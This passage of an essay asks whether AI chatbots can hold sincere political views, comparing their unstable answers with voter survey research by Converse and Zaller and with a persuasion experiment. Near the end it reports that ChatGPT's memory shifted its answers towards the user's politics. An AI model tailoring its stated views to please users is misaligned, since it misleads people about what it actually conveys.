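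Their own randomised experiment shows why the pattern can matter without any belief behind it. American voters who discussed a policy issue with a language model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. This effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side, which are the ones where we have least reason to call it sincere. The researchers detected no persuasion when the model had no such instruction.

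The behavioural definition may be enough for anyone concerned about the influence of chatbots. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the assistant is sincere, because a committed socialist and an actor who always plays one could produce the same pattern of behaviour.

### Many people would fail a strict test

Holding models to a standard of consistency that most people don't meet would be unfair. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 20% of voters have ideologically consistent views. Sincerity doesn't require consistency across issues, since a voter can sincerely want both lower taxes and more public spending. But many people also give unstable answers on a single issue.

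In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same survey questions two years apart. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, while random answers would have produced 10 in 20. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and had answered more or less at random. Political scientists now call such answers non-attitudes.

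John Zaller argued instead in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and build an answer on the spot from whichever ones come to mind. A person who thinks of struggling hospitals may support a tax rise, but may oppose it a week later after thinking of their own payslip. Neither answer is random or insincere, even though the person had no ready-made opinion to report.

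Both explanations can fit Converse's figure. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest choose a side at random, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% will take the same side twice. If everybody has mixed considerations that favour one side 77% of the time, the figure is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%. Researchers can't interview a person a hundred times without the person remembering, but a language model starts each new conversation from the same state, so they can question it repeatedly. A model that supports a wealth tax in 77 of 100 new conversations has a stable tendency to support it, although any single answer may go the other way.

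Zaller's account fits such a model surprisingly well. The model's weights contain a fixed stock of arguments and characters, and the prompt affects which of them come up. If people who fit this account can have political views, unstable questionnaire answers don't by themselves show that a model has none.

The more important difference is that a person goes on living after the survey and can act on a view. They can vote on it, donate money in support of it or lose a friend over it, and they may remember what they said last week and feel discomfort if they now say the opposite. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that models lack the pressures that make people at least partly coherent, including this discomfort, loyalty to a group and concern for reputation. Even a person who answers a question about housing policy at random will usually have other views that they act on at some sacrifice, so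 we don't doubt that they are capable of sincerity.

An assistant that starts every conversation afresh has much less chance to show this. It can be consistent within a chat, but it can't stand by a position the following week or explain why it has since changed its mind. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model can have beliefs without stability over time, and they expect the question to matter more as models gain lasting memory. Memory alone wouldn't be enough. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards the user's politics. For memory to support a sincere view, an assistant would have to remember its own past commitments and keep to them with users who disagreed, unless it had found a reason to give them up.
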